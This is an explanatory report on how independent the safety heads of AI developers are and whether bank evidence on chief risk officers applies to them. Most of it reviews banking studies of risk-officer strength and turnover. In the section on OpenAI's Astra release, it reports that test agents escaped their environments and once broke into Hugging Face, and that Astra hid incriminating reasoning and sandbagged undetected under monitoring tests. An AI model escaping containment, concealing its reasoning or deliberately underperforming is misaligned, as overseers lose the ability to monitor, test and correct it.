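# Independence and turnover of safety leaders at AI developers

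## What a head of safety does and what independence means

Companies that develop the most capable AI models employ people to judge whether a model is safe enough to train further, use inside the company or release. The most senior of these people is the company's safety head, whatever their title. Safety heads work for the company whose plans they may have to delay, so it matters who can appoint, pay, overrule and dismiss them. Banks have had a similar post, the chief risk officer (CRO), since the 1990s, and economists have studied whether banks with strong risk officers take less risk. AI developers are too few and too young for similar studies, so arguments about safety heads rely heavily on evidence from banks.

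### A release decision with inconclusive tests

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI staff concluded that their next model, Astra, had done so well in several days of tests that they "cannot rule out" Critical, the company's top danger level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. Earlier models had been one level lower, at High.

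Several groups had a stake in the release of Astra. OpenAI wanted to sell the model, and customers wanted to use it. People who defend computer systems also wanted it, because it could help them find and fix flaws before attackers exploited them. Owners of systems that Astra might attack had reason to worry about its release, and recent events had given them another. Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026) reports that in the preceding three weeks, OpenAI's test agents had escaped their test environments at least three times and had once broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. The US government also had an interest, and a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

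These groups can disagree even when they agree on the facts, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose a model released today might cause a disaster that two more months of work would prevent. The disaster would cost the company $500 million and everyone else $10 billion. Waiting would cost the company $100 million and its customers another $100 million. If the chance of disaster is 5 percent, the company's expected loss from releasing now is 0.05 × $500 million, or $25 million, far less than the $100 million it would lose by waiting. For everyone together, the expected loss from release is 0.05 × $10.5 billion, or $525 million, far more than the $200 million cost of waiting. With these figures, the company's interest conflicts with the overall interest whenever the chance of disaster is between about 2 and 20 percent. Below 2 percent, waiting is a mistake for everybody. The decision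 therefore depends heavily on the estimated chance of disaster, and when a test is inconclusive, people can pick the estimate that suits them.

OpenAI chose to slow down, pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules while it continued testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September, Astra had taken over a hardened browser in expert-led tests and run commands on the computer behind it, and the company had rated the model Critical. OpenAI released Astra two days later with new safeguards and limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities. Neither post names the person who made the decision or mentions whether anyone disagreed.

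Such decisions have since become common. Later in September OpenAI withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

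### The work of a safety head

A developer sets the rules for such decisions in a safety framework, a document that describes how it will test models for severe dangers and which safeguards each level of danger requires. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Frameworks began as voluntary promises, but in the European Union they now also help developers comply with the AI Act, which places duties on providers of the most advanced models. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet those duties. They apply from August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's chapter on safety and security the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure the most advanced models.

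The core of a safety head's job is to decide whether the evidence puts a model above or below a danger level defined in a framework. OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness*, a job listing from the end of 2025, describes the work around that decision. The holder builds tests of what models can do, works out who could use the models to cause harm and how, oversees the design of safeguards against dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and revises the framework as new risks appear. The holder also interprets the test results and makes sure that they "directly inform launch decisions", which is a weaker role than making those decisions. SiliconANGLE (2025) described a somewhat stronger role, in which the holder also sets risk thresholds and determines when a model needs further safeguards or restrictions.

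Safety staff also write the reports that developers publish with their models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the summary for Astra, reports better resistance to misuse and fewer attempts to exceed instructions. It also reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating material out of the reasoning it writes before acting, which OpenAI partly relies on to monitor its models. In tests that pushed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected. A company gains little from publishing such findings at launch, so somebody has to insist on including them. David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, later wrote that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader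 who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

Titles vary because each developer sets the boundaries of the job for itself. One company may treat safety as a branch of research, another as a matter of policy or security, and these boundaries can change. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI put safety and research under one new vice-president in July 2026. A title is therefore a poor guide to what its holder can do. Bank supervisors faced the same problem, so their guidelines on CROs cover any officer who does the same work under another title, provided the post meets the same conditions.

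### The chief risk officer and the three lines

A chief risk officer (CRO) measures and limits a bank's risks across all its business lines. The standard description comes from *Corporate governance* (2026), guidelines from the Basel Committee, the body in which central banks and bank supervisors agree on common rules. The board decides how much risk the bank should take. The CRO turns that decision into limits, monitors whether the business keeps to them, and challenges decisions that create large risks. The CRO should not run any business that earns revenue. Eric Holmquist, a consultant and former bank CRO, told the trade publication Banking Dive that the CRO builds the bank's risk programme and gives business leaders an effective challenge.

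The post is part of a system that banks call the three lines of defence. The first line is the people who take the risks, such as the lenders who make loans, and they remain responsible for those risks. The second line, which includes the CRO's staff and the compliance department, checks the risks that the first line takes. The third line is internal audit, which examines whether the first two lines have done their work and reports to the board.

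Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, applied the scheme to an AI company. Research and product teams would form the first line, under executives such as the chief technology officer. A risk team under a CRO would form the second, with help from the lawyers, and internal auditors would form the third. The auditors might commission outside experts to attack a model and check whether the other teams had missed anything. At the time, Schuett found no sign that the large technology companies or the smaller AI laboratories had adopted the scheme, although the large companies did have internal auditors.

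In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors that Schuett cites, 75 percent said their organisation followed the scheme, but he found no good study of whether it reduces risk. Researchers cannot assign company structures at random, and firms apply the scheme so differently that comparisons mean little. Critics say that staff in the second line may work too closely with the people who make the money and adopt their attitudes, or may lack the skill to challenge them. They may also fail to notice that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Having three lines can also make people complacent, since each group may assume that another has caught the problem.

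OpenAI's listing asks one person to oversee the design of safeguards and also to interpret the tests that show whether a model is safe to launch. In a bank, the business would do the first task and its checkers would do the second. The Basel Committee warns against this kind of overlap, saying that risk managers should not oversee activities they used to be responsible for. The overlap arises because the people who understand a new safeguard well enough to judge it are often those who built it. As a result, many safety heads at AI developers must evaluate some of their own work. Schuett thought AI companies should arguably avoid giving second-line duties to their technical safety teams.

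### Six questions about independence

A head of safety is independent if they can reach and report an unwelcome judgement, and the people being judged do not control the safety head's post, pay, staff or information. No employee can be fully independent of the company, so this definition requires independence only from the executives and product leaders who want to launch a product. Six questions can be used to check for it, and the Basel Committee has answered each one for chief risk officers at banks.

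| Question | The Basel Committee's answer for a CRO | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the person? | The board or its risk committee approves both | An executive dismisses the author of a bad report |
| To whom does the person report? | Directly to the board or its risk committee | A superior with a launch date softens the findings |
| Who sets the person's pay? | The board or its risk committee approves it | A bonus comes to depend on launches |
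| What information does the person see? | Everything necessary, from every business line that could create a large risk | The person judges a selection that others have made |
| What staff and budget does the person control? | A skilled staff willing to challenge the business, on a budget that the board approves | Tests go undone for want of people or computing time |
| Can the person reach the board alone? | Yes, with no executive directors in the room | Directors hear only the management's version |

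These are guidelines, and national authorities apply them as they see fit. Some banks have gone further in their written rules. James Lam, a risk consultant who chaired the risk committee of E*Trade Bank, told Banking Dive that he had sought a written rule there barring the chief executive from hiring or firing the CRO, or changing the CRO's pay, without the committee's approval.

Independence comes in degrees, and one missing protection can undermine the others. A safety head whom only the board can dismiss is still in a weak position if the product team decides which test results to pass on. Outsiders can also learn about some protections more easily than others. A company can state in one sentence who its safety head reports to, but only insiders know whether the safety team had enough computing time to finish its tests.

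The question about pay should cover the form of pay as well as who sets it. OpenAI offered its Head of Preparedness $555,000 a year plus equity, Fortune (2025) reported. Even if a wholly independent committee had set that package, the value of the equity would rise and fall with the value of the company. Equity may give a safety leader some reason to prevent a disaster, since a disaster would destroy its value too. But it exposes its owner only to the company's losses, which were less than a twentieth of the total in the calculation above.

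An outside auditor avoids some of these ties, but Schuett argues that outsiders often lack context, that companies may withhold sensitive research from them, and that an audit covers only one point in time. He would use outside auditors in addition to independent people inside the company.

### Authority, expertise and integrity

Authority is the power to change a decision, for example by delaying a launch. People often confuse it with independence because the two tend to appear in the same job descriptions, but bankers have deliberately separated them. Holmquist told Banking Dive that the CRO "should lead by influence, not by authority", and that the industry has moved away from seeing the post as one with a veto. The Basel Committee is concerned that a CRO who sits on the committee that approves loans may one day have to criticise a loan that he or she approved. Some banks therefore let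 the CRO block a loan but never approve one. Signing off a launch similarly makes it harder for a safety head to report a month later that the tests missed something.

Expertise is the ability to tell a good test from a bad one. An independent official who lacks it can be misled, without realizing it, by anyone who has it.

Integrity is the hardest of the three to separate from independence, because people show both by delivering bad news. But integrity is a quality of the person, while independence is a quality of the post. Holmquist wanted CROs who could go "toe-to-toe with senior management", and a brave person may do so from a weak position and suffer for it. If the company then appoints a more timid successor, the reports of bad news stop. When the post is independent, the reporting of bad news depends less on who holds it.

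Two invented cases test the definition. In the first, a co-founder of an AI company takes charge of safety. She sits on the board, sees every result, can have as many staff as she wants, and could stop a launch with one message. Nobody can easily dismiss her. By most of the six questions, she looks more independent than any CRO. But she helped to set the launch plan, and most of her wealth is in the company's shares. She is one of the people whose judgement a head of safety needs to check, so giving her the job leaves nobody to check it. Even if she is entirely honest, she may accept a 10 percent chance of disaster, because the company in the calculation above does better by releasing at that level of risk. The six questions are useful only if the head of safety is separate from the people being judged.

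In the second case, the company hires a retired regulator for a fixed five-year term. The board sets his fee, which includes no shares. He has full access to information, has his own staff and budget, and meets the directors privately. He meets every criterion for independence. He then tells the board that the tests do not support a release, and the company releases the model the next morning. His independence did not prevent the release, though his report leaves a record that a court, a regulator or a later board might use. To reduce risk directly, he would need some authority of his own or directors willing to use theirs.

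### The argument from banks to AI developers

The case for treating safety heads as banks treat their risk officers has three premises and a conclusion.

1. In banks, independent and powerful risk officers reduce risk.
2. In banks, turnover among risk officers signals trouble.
3. AI developers resemble banks in the respects that make the first two premises true.
4. Therefore AI developers should strengthen their safety heads, and outsiders should treat the departures of safety heads as warnings.

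The first premise is causal, and the evidence for it comes from statistical studies of many banks over many years. These studies need a measure of the risk officer's position, such as the Risk Management Index, which scores the strength and independence of a bank's risk function. They also have to account for the possibility that a bank may appoint a strong CRO because it is already cautious, in which case the appointment didn't cause the caution. And a score that combines strength with independence can't be used to separate their effects, which matters for anyone choosing between the co-founder and the regulator.

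The second premise requires less, because a departure can be a useful warning without causing any harm. But to show that it is a warning, researchers must count departures at healthy banks as well as at failing ones, and accounts of single failures don't include that comparison. Silicon Valley Bank had no CRO for much of 2022 and collapsed in March 2023, but the case does not show how many banks went through a similar gap and came to no harm.

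No data set can settle the third premise, so the evidence for it is a comparison of how the two kinds of company work. In both, people who gain from taking a risk bear only part of the loss if it goes wrong, but the differences are large. A bank CRO can talk to a supervisor outside the bank and check forecasts against long records of loans and losses, while a safety head has to judge dangers that in their worst forms have never occurred. Schuett gave two more reasons to doubt that findings from other industries would carry over: AI companies are built around research, and the risks of a general-purpose technology are broader than those of most products.

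The conclusion's advice to strengthen safety heads depends on the first and third premises, and its advice to treat departures as warnings depends on the second and third, so either could be right even if the other is wrong. The advice to strengthen safety heads also depends on a judgement about the downsides of blocking launches. A safety head who blocked every launch would reduce the risk from new models, but would also keep a model like Astra from the people trying to repair the flaws it can find.

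## Do banks with stronger risk officers take less risk?

Banks with stronger risk officers probably take less risk, though the effect may be small. Large US banks with senior, well-paid chief risk officers and active risk committees lost somewhat less on their worst days in the stock market than otherwise similar banks. The main evidence comes from two versions of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, a study by the finance economists Ellul and Yerramilli. The 2010 version introduced the Risk Management Index (RMI) and reported large effects. The 2012 version added more years, changed several measures and reported smaller effects. The *Journal of Finance* published the revised study in 2013.

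There is good reason to expect stronger risk officers to have some effect. A trader can raise this year's bonus by taking a risk that earns a little in most years but occasionally loses a fortune, such as selling insurance against a housing crash. Creditors who expect a government rescue have little reason to object, and outsiders find it hard to tell whether the profits come from skill or from this kind of risk. A strong risk officer inside the bank may be the only person with both the information and the motive to intervene. But banks may appoint risk officers to satisfy supervisors and leave the real power with the trading desks. Ellul and Yerramilli mention David Andrukonis, a risk manager at the mortgage company Freddie Mac, whose warnings about subprime loans failed to restrain senior managers.

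### How the index works

The RMI combines six measures, which Ellul and Yerramilli collected by hand from banks' annual reports and regulatory filings.

| Measure | How a bank scores in a given year | Average |
|---|---|---|
| CRO present | 1 if an officer oversees risk across the whole bank, otherwise 0 | 0.81 |
| CRO executive | 1 if that person is an executive officer | 0.40 |
| CRO in top five | 1 if that person is among the five best-paid executives | 0.21 |
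| CRO centrality | The CRO's pay, without shares and options, divided by the CEO's total pay | 0.31 |
| Risk committee experience | 1 if an independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in banking or finance | 0.31 |
| Active risk committee | 1 if the committee met more often than the average bank's did | 0.44 |

Officers with other titles, such as chief credit officer, count as CROs if they do the same job. The pay measure leaves out shares and options because an officer who gains from a rising share price has less reason to restrain the traders. By that standard, the equity in OpenAI's offer to its Head of Preparedness would not make the post stronger.

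The economists combined the six numbers into one score using principal component analysis. This method puts the measures on a common scale, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results. The weights are those that make the scores differ as much as possible from bank to bank, subject to a limit on the weights' overall size. Measures that tend to rise and fall together get the most weight. The economists therefore didn't have to guess whether rank matters more than pay, but the weights may have little to do with how much each measure reduces risk. They recalculated the weights every year from that year's data alone, so a bank's score for 1999 uses no later data.

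Pay data were also missing for some CROs, because US companies have to publish pay only for their five best-paid executives. For these CROs, Ellul and Yerramilli estimated pay as a share of the CEO's by subtracting one percentage point from the fifth executive's share. This probably overstates the standing of many junior CROs, which would make a real difference between banks harder to detect.

The economists meant the index to measure independence as well as strength, but it captures strength much better. It records how much the CRO earns, but not who decides the amount, who can dismiss the CRO, whether the CRO reports to the board, or what information the CRO's staff can see. A CRO with a high salary and executive rank may be powerful inside the bank and still depend entirely on the chief executive's goodwill. One alternative version of the index, which gave similar results, added whether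 the bank's main management committee on risk reported to the board, but not whether the CRO did.

### What a higher score is worth

The 2012 study covers the 72 publicly listed companies among the 100 largest bank holding companies, the parent companies of US banking groups, at the end of 2007. These 72 held 78 percent of the banking system's assets. For each bank and each year from 1995 to 2010, Ellul and Yerramilli measured tail risk, the average loss on the bank's shares over the worst 5 percent of trading days, about 12 or 13 days a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7 percent. They tested whether banks with a high RMI in one year had lower tail risk in the next, after allowing for size, profits, recent share returns, capital, funding, bad loans and other differences.

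In comparisons between banks, an RMI one standard deviation (0.28 points) higher was associated with 5.4 percent lower tail risk. In comparisons of the same bank across years, it was associated with 13.2 percent lower tail risk. Just before the financial crisis, Bank of America's RMI was slightly more than one standard deviation above Citigroup's, and both banks later needed large government bailouts.

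In the comparison of each bank with itself, one extra point of RMI went with 0.022 less tail risk, so 0.28 points went with about 0.006 less, a drop from 4.7 percent to about 4.1 percent. If the bank's shares were worth $10 billion, its average loss on a very bad day would fall from $470 million to about $408 million. With the smaller estimate, it would fall to about $445 million.

Both estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval around the 13.2 percent figure runs from about 1 percent to 25 percent. Scores also changed slowly, so a jump of 0.28 points was rare at any single bank. The bank, the year and a few facts about the bank's business accounted for 95 percent of the variation in scores. The remaining variation was typically about 0.06 points, and an increase of that size would be associated with a fall in tail risk of about 3 percent.

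The effect also does not appear in the raw data, where the correlation between the RMI and the next year's tail risk was practically zero (−0.03). Large banks had both higher scores and higher tail risk, so the benefit of a high score appears only after adjusting for size. That adjustment is reasonable, but the result depends on making it correctly.

The differences were larger in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. Banks that had scored one standard deviation higher in 2005 and 2006 had 10.6 percent lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and annual share returns about 9 percentage points higher. Their profits relative to assets were 89 percent higher, but this percentage exaggerates the difference because average profits had fallen so low. The pattern for share returns and tail risk held when Ellul and Yerramilli added ten investment firms, including Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns. By then, having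 a CRO did little to distinguish one bank from another, because the share of banks with one had risen from 40 percent in 1994 to 97 percent in 2007 and 100 percent in 2008.

None of these results is about bank failure. Tail risk measures losses to shareholders, and a bank can have many bad days and survive. Corus Bankshares had the lowest pre-crisis score of all 72 companies, and its bank failed in 2009. But Wachovia scored above average and had to sell itself to Wells Fargo during the crisis.

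### What changed between the two versions

Writers often cite the 2010 and 2012 versions interchangeably, but they differ in ways that matter.

| | 2010 version | 2012 version |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | 74 | 72 |
| Years of risk data | 2000–2008 | 1995–2010 |
| Parts of the index | Five, without CRO presence | Six |
| Days used for tail risk | The stock market's worst 5 percent | The bank's own worst 5 percent |
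| Fall in tail risk for a one-standard-deviation rise in RMI, within a bank | 0.62 standard deviations | 0.19 standard deviations |
| Private mortgage securities held in the crisis | Fewer at high-scoring banks | No significant difference after full adjustment for size |
| Profits and share returns in the crisis | No significant difference | Higher at high-scoring banks |

The row on mortgage securities is the most important. Private mortgage securities were central to the crisis, and in 2010 Ellul and Yerramilli reported that banks with strong risk functions had held fewer of them. This was their most direct evidence that risk officers had kept banks away from a specific danger. In the 2012 version, the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant after they accounted for the very largest banks' disproportionately large holdings. A similar finding about derivatives trading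 also disappeared. The 2012 study is therefore stronger evidence about how banks fared than about which risks they chose.

The tail-risk result was also fragile in the 2010 version. When Ellul and Yerramilli adjusted for how closely the CEO's pay followed the share price, the p-value rose to 0.19, so chance alone would produce a result at least that strong about one time in five. The result holds after a similar adjustment in the 2012 version, but the main test there compares banks with one another, which is less demanding than comparing each bank with its own past.

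The evidence doesn't show which part of a strong risk function to copy. The economists split the index into the CRO's relative pay and the quality of the board's risk committee. In the 2010 version, the CRO's relative pay predicted lower overall risk during the crisis, but the committee's quality did not. In the 2012 version, lower tail risk during the crisis was associated mainly with better committees. When they compared each bank with itself over the whole period, neither part had a significant relationship with tail risk. Perhaps a powerful CRO needs a competent committee to listen, and the combination matters more than either part. A simpler explanation, also consistent with the data, is that 72 banks are too few to tell.

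### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined the CRO's reporting line, which the RMI leaves out. It measured US banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008, so it covers performance in one crisis, not risk-taking or failure. Banks whose CRO reported directly to the board had returns about 24 percentage points higher than other banks, after adjustment for size, capital and other characteristics. Banks whose CRO reported to the CEO had returns about 28 points lower. These differences are large, given that the average return was −26 percent among the larger banks for which the study had reporting-line data.

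They also come from very few banks. Aebi and his co-authors had data on reporting lines for 85 banks. Only seven had a CRO who reported to the board, six had a CRO who reported to the CEO, and the other 72 fell into neither group. In a group of six, one bank whose return is 100 points worse than expected lowers the average by 17 points. The result was statistically significant and also appeared in the banks' profits, so it deserves some weight, but it cannot support a precise estimate of what a new reporting line would achieve.

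In the same study's larger sample of 372 banks, the 47 with a CRO on the executive board had almost exactly the same crisis returns as the rest, although executive rank is one of the things that raises a bank's RMI.

Merely having a risk committee did not go with better returns either. In the smaller sample, having one went with returns 31 points lower, but each meeting a year went with returns about 5 points higher. By those figures, a committee had to meet six or seven times a year before its bank did better than a bank without one. The average committee met about four times. Aebi and colleagues also found that banks with more finance experts on the whole board did no better in the crisis, and in some tests did worse. This is in some tension with the RMI, which rates banks higher for financial experience on the risk committee. Experts may be better at spotting bad risks but also more comfortable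 taking them.

Loan defaults are a more direct sign of risk-taking than share prices, because a lender chooses its borrowers. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009), in *Financial regulation and securitization*, studied subprime mortgages that lenders made and then sold to investors. They measured a risk manager's power by the manager's share of the total pay of the lender's five best-paid executives. Lenders with relatively powerful risk managers made loans that defaulted less often, but more heavily regulated lenders made worse loans.

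### Cautious banks and strong officers

A cautious bank that hires a strong risk officer will have a high RMI and low losses even if the officer has no effect. But a bank that plans to take large risks may also hire a strong officer to manage them, and its risky business will then make the officer look less effective than they are.

Ellul and Yerramilli found signs both that riskier banks appoint stronger risk officers and that more cautious banks do. Higher-scoring banks had less capital, relied more on short-term borrowing and traded far more derivatives, as one would expect if risky banks needed strong risk officers more. Scores were also higher at banks where the CEO's pay rewarded volatility. But the evidence from after the Russian financial crisis of 1998 fits the explanation about cautious banks better. Banks whose shares fell most on their worst days in 1998 had lower scores over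 the following decade, and they did not raise their scores faster than other banks did. If banks had chosen their risk officers to match their risks, those hurt most in 1998 should have improved their scores the most.

Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of lasting differences in culture, since a consistently cautious bank is cautious in every year. But it can't remove the effect of changes in a board's attitude to risk. A board that becomes more cautious may promote the CRO and cut the bank's risks in the same year, which would make the promotion seem to have caused the cut.

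To deal with this, Ellul and Yerramilli looked for something that would change a bank's RMI without otherwise affecting its risk. For each bank, they calculated how much other banks of similar size had raised their scores between 1998 and 2000, and used this to predict the bank's own score in later years. Those other banks' decisions should not depend on changes in the bank's own appetite for risk. Higher predicted scores were again associated with lower tail risk. The estimate for 2001 to 2010 was almost the same as the one from comparing each bank with itself over time, but it was significant only at the 10 percent level.

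The method works only if the other banks' decisions were connected to the bank's later risk solely through the strength of its risk officer, and there is some reason to doubt that. Scores rose fastest in 2000, just after Congress loosened the limits on what banks could do. If banks of different sizes used their new freedom differently, a bank's size group would predict both the strength of its risk officer and its later business. Adjusting for size helps but probably does not remove the problem.

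The study's other test used each bank's earlier history to allow for the possibility that past losses affect both current risk and the current RMI. It implied that a one-standard-deviation rise in the RMI would cut average tail risk by more than half, which is hard to believe when the other methods gave 5 to 13 percent. The method's assumptions passed a check with a p-value of 1.000, but statisticians treat a value that high as a warning that the check may have lost its power to detect a problem.

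Ellul and Yerramilli concluded that changes in banks' appetite for risk could not explain the whole relationship, and they admitted that it was very difficult to separate the effect of risk appetite from that of the risk function. Strong risk functions probably reduce losses, but the 13 percent figure doesn't measure the benefit of promoting a CRO. The evidence on reporting lines is weaker, because Aebi and colleagues had no comparable way to test for causation and said that no valid instruments existed. Their governance data came from before the crisis, so the crisis could not have caused the reporting lines, but a prudent board could have chosen both the reporting line and the safer loans.

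### JPMorgan's trading loss

JPMorgan Chase had the fifth-highest pre-crisis RMI among the 72 companies, at 1.18 against an average of about 0.67. In 2012, when it had a firm-wide CRO and a board risk committee, it lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, which are bets on whether companies will repay their debts. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits, made the trades.

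The bank had plenty of warnings. A US Senate subcommittee that investigated the loss reported in 2013 that the unit had broken its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. In January the unit's trades helped push the whole bank over a limit on value at risk, an estimate of how much the bank could lose on a bad day. Managers temporarily raised the limit. The unit then switched to a new model that cut its estimated risk by about half, and the traders kept adding to their positions. The bank's own inquiry found that some of the unit's risk staff did not see themselves as independent of the unit's business or feel able to ask hard questions.

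An index of the CRO's rank and pay could not have shown any of this, because the weakness was several levels below the CRO. The risk staff closest to the trades deferred to the traders, and the bank changed how it measured risk when the results were inconvenient. JPMorgan survived easily and still made a record profit that year. The case shows that a bank can have a strong risk function on paper and still fail to control a risk that its own systems have flagged hundreds of times. But one case can't overturn a statistical pattern, and a bank with a weaker risk function might have lost more.

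### From banks to AI developers

Risk officers are useful in banks because the people who gain from a risk bear only part of the loss. AI developers have the same basic problem, so a strong safety head would plausibly help them too, but this doesn't mean the bank estimates apply to them.

Banks can measure their losses, and investors reprice a listed bank on about 250 trading days a year. A safety head has no comparable data on the worst dangers of AI. The first tests of Astra, for example, left far more room for argument than a breached dollar limit does. JPMorgan's managers were able to explain away a number, and an inconclusive test should be even easier to explain away, especially when the developer designs it. A safety head therefore needs control over the methods of measurement even more than a CRO does.

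Share prices would also be a poor measure of success for AI safety. They reflect only what shareholders stand to lose, so a developer could lower its own tail risk and leave almost all the danger to everyone else. Investors are also unlikely to demand stronger safety heads before a crisis. In the 2012 study, banks with a high RMI had better share returns during the crisis but not in ordinary years, so shareholders seem to have rewarded good risk management only after things went wrong. However, those banks were somewhat more profitable in ordinary years, which suggests that strong controls need not be expensive.

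AI developers also work under newer rules than banks do. Bank CROs work alongside supervisors, capital requirements and long-established accounting standards, and the studies measure what a stronger officer adds to these. Safety frameworks and the EU's duties for AI developers are a few years old at most. An internal officer may matter more where outside checks are weak. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this kind of substitution inside banks, since those with less capital or fewer financial experts on the board tended to have stronger risk functions. But a safety head who is ignored often can't point to a regulator's rule, as a CRO can, and has only the company's own framework, which the company can rewrite.

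The number of decisions may be the most important difference between banks and AI developers. A bank makes thousands of loans and trades, so an officer who improves each of them slightly can usefully reduce the total loss. An AI developer makes a few very large decisions. Suppose that in the invented release decision described earlier, a stronger safety head reduced the 5 percent chance of disaster by 13 percent, the larger of the bank figures, used here only for scale. The chance would fall to 4.35 percent and the expected loss from $525 million to about $457 million, still more than twice the cost of waiting. The safety head would have to bring the chance below about 2 percent or get the release delayed, and the general influence that the RMI measures may not be enough for either.

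## Turnover and vacancies among bank risk officers

Large banks change their chief risk officers (CROs) often, and nobody seems to have shown that banks that change them more often are more likely to fail. The belief that a CRO's departure signals trouble comes mostly from a few famous failures. Studies of directors, auditors and senior managers give this belief some indirect support, but they also show that banks sometimes replace people because supervisors have found a problem.

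### How often banks change risk officers

In 2018 the average chief risk officer (CRO) at the 50 largest US bank holding companies had been in the post for 3.54 years, down from 4.10 years in 2017. The figures come from Second Line Advisors (2018), a New York firm that recruits risk and compliance executives. Sixteen of the 50 CROs had held the post for a year or less. American Banker reported from the same survey that 38 percent of CROs at banks with more than $250 billion in assets had served for less than a year, compared with 27 percent at the others.

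The survey averages the time that current CROs have served so far, not the length of their complete terms. Someone appointed last month counts as almost zero, even if she goes on to serve for ten years. Because the survey covers only 50 people, the retirement of one CRO after 15 years lowers the average by about 0.3 years. The number of new arrivals is a better measure of turnover, and it suggests that around three in ten of these banks changed CRO within a year.

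Most of the reasons American Banker reported for the turnover were harmless. A few CROs had retired. The job had grown to include technology and strategy, so banks wanted people with different backgrounds, and they often hired them from rivals. Seven of the 50 CROs had also taken over within 18 months of a change of chief executive. New chief executives may simply like to choose their own teams. If so, they have more say over who holds the post than the Basel Committee's guidelines suggest.

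Newer figures are scarce. *Risk Governance*, Afaneh's 2023 doctoral thesis at Brunel University London, covers 241 US commercial banks from 2016 to 2019. Chief risk officers had served an average of 4.46 years at banks with at least $10 billion in assets and 5.05 years at smaller ones. The difference could be due to chance.

Vacancies are harder to count than changes, because many banks have no chief risk officer (CRO) post to fill. Bank Director's *When Do You Need a Chief Risk Officer* reports a 2026 survey in which only 54 percent of banks had a CRO. Small banks often give the work to other staff. Banks with $50 billion or more in assets must have a CRO, Banking Dive reports, so a vacancy matters more there. But even a very large bank can take a long time to fill a senior risk post. Clifford Rossi, a former CRO of Citigroup's consumer lending group, said in ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief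 Risk Officer for Months* (2023) that his post had been open for eight months before he joined in 2007.

### Long service and bad loans

Afaneh tested whether banks with longer-serving chief risk officers had lower risk, and found that they had slightly fewer bad loans. In the simplest model, each extra year of service was associated with a 0.007 percentage point lower ratio of bad loans to total loans, which averaged 0.574 percent. Five extra years would therefore correspond to a ratio about 6 percent below the average. At a bank with $10 billion in loans, that would mean about $54 million in bad loans instead of $57 million.

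This result was statistically significant in two of the four models. One of the other two was a fixed-effects model, which compares each bank with itself over time. Its estimate was larger, at 0.014 percentage points a year, but too imprecise to rule out an effect of zero. A standard test of which model fit the data better favoured fixed effects. Afaneh nevertheless counted a relationship as significant if it was significant in the simplest model, so the thesis's summary is more confident than its tables justify.

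The findings for other kinds of risk were mixed. Banks with longer-serving CROs had more capital relative to their risks, but only in the two models where they also had fewer bad loans. Three of the four models showed no relationship between tenure and insolvency risk, measured by comparing a bank's profits and capital with how much its profits varied. Longer tenure went with higher profits in most models.

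Even a firm correlation could reflect reverse causation, since a bank whose loans go bad may replace its CRO. Studies of the Risk Management Index have the same problem. The correlation may also reflect timing, because bad loans fell across the US banking industry between 2016 and 2019, while any CRO who stayed throughout gained three years of service. Afaneh's model did not adjust separately for the year.

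One result in the thesis also conflicts with the evidence on powerful risk officers. Banks whose CRO was an executive officer had more bad loans, by 0.135 percentage points in the simplest model, nearly a quarter of the average. Perhaps banks with riskier loans give their CROs a higher rank. If so, the tenure result could be equally misleading, since it comes from the same data and methods.

No study seems to have isolated the effect of chief risk officer turnover on bank failure. *Skilled Labor Mobility and Bank Default* (Ongena, Heo and Midili, 2025) comes closest. It used job advertisements to measure how mobile each bank's skilled staff were, and found that greater mobility raised the bank's probability of default. The whole effect came from demand for risk officers. It was concentrated in banks that were losing more employees than they gained, and was weaker where the law restricted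 workers' freedom to change jobs.

The study gives good reason to think that a bank can suffer when it loses people who understand its risks. But it measures demand for risk staff in general, and a bank can lose many of its risk analysts while its CRO stays for ten years. The study may therefore be more relevant to the depth of a risk department than to its CRO.

Research on ordinary employees also links turnover to bank risk. *Labor Turnover, Information Production, and Bank Risk* (Norden, Van Doornik and Wang, 2025) tracks employees of Brazilian banks from 2003 to 2019. Banks with higher turnover had thinner buffers against losses, faster loan growth and lower profits, and the effects were stronger when banks lost loan officers' experience. Loan officers who leave take their knowledge of borrowers with them, and their replacements need time to acquire it. *Another use of voluntary turnover*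 (Klement) describes a study by Vladimir Mukharlyamov of more than 250,000 employees at 224 banks. Banks where turnover was about 8 percent higher lost 13.2 percent more of their share value in 2008.

Departures can also result from trouble. Baghai, Thell and colleagues found in *Talent in Distressed Firms* that Swedish companies lost their most skilled workers as they approached financial distress. Skilled workers have the best chance of finding other jobs and may see the trouble coming before outsiders do. Departures can be a warning sign whether they cause the trouble or result from it, but a board needs to know which to judge whether keeping its CRO would make the bank safer.

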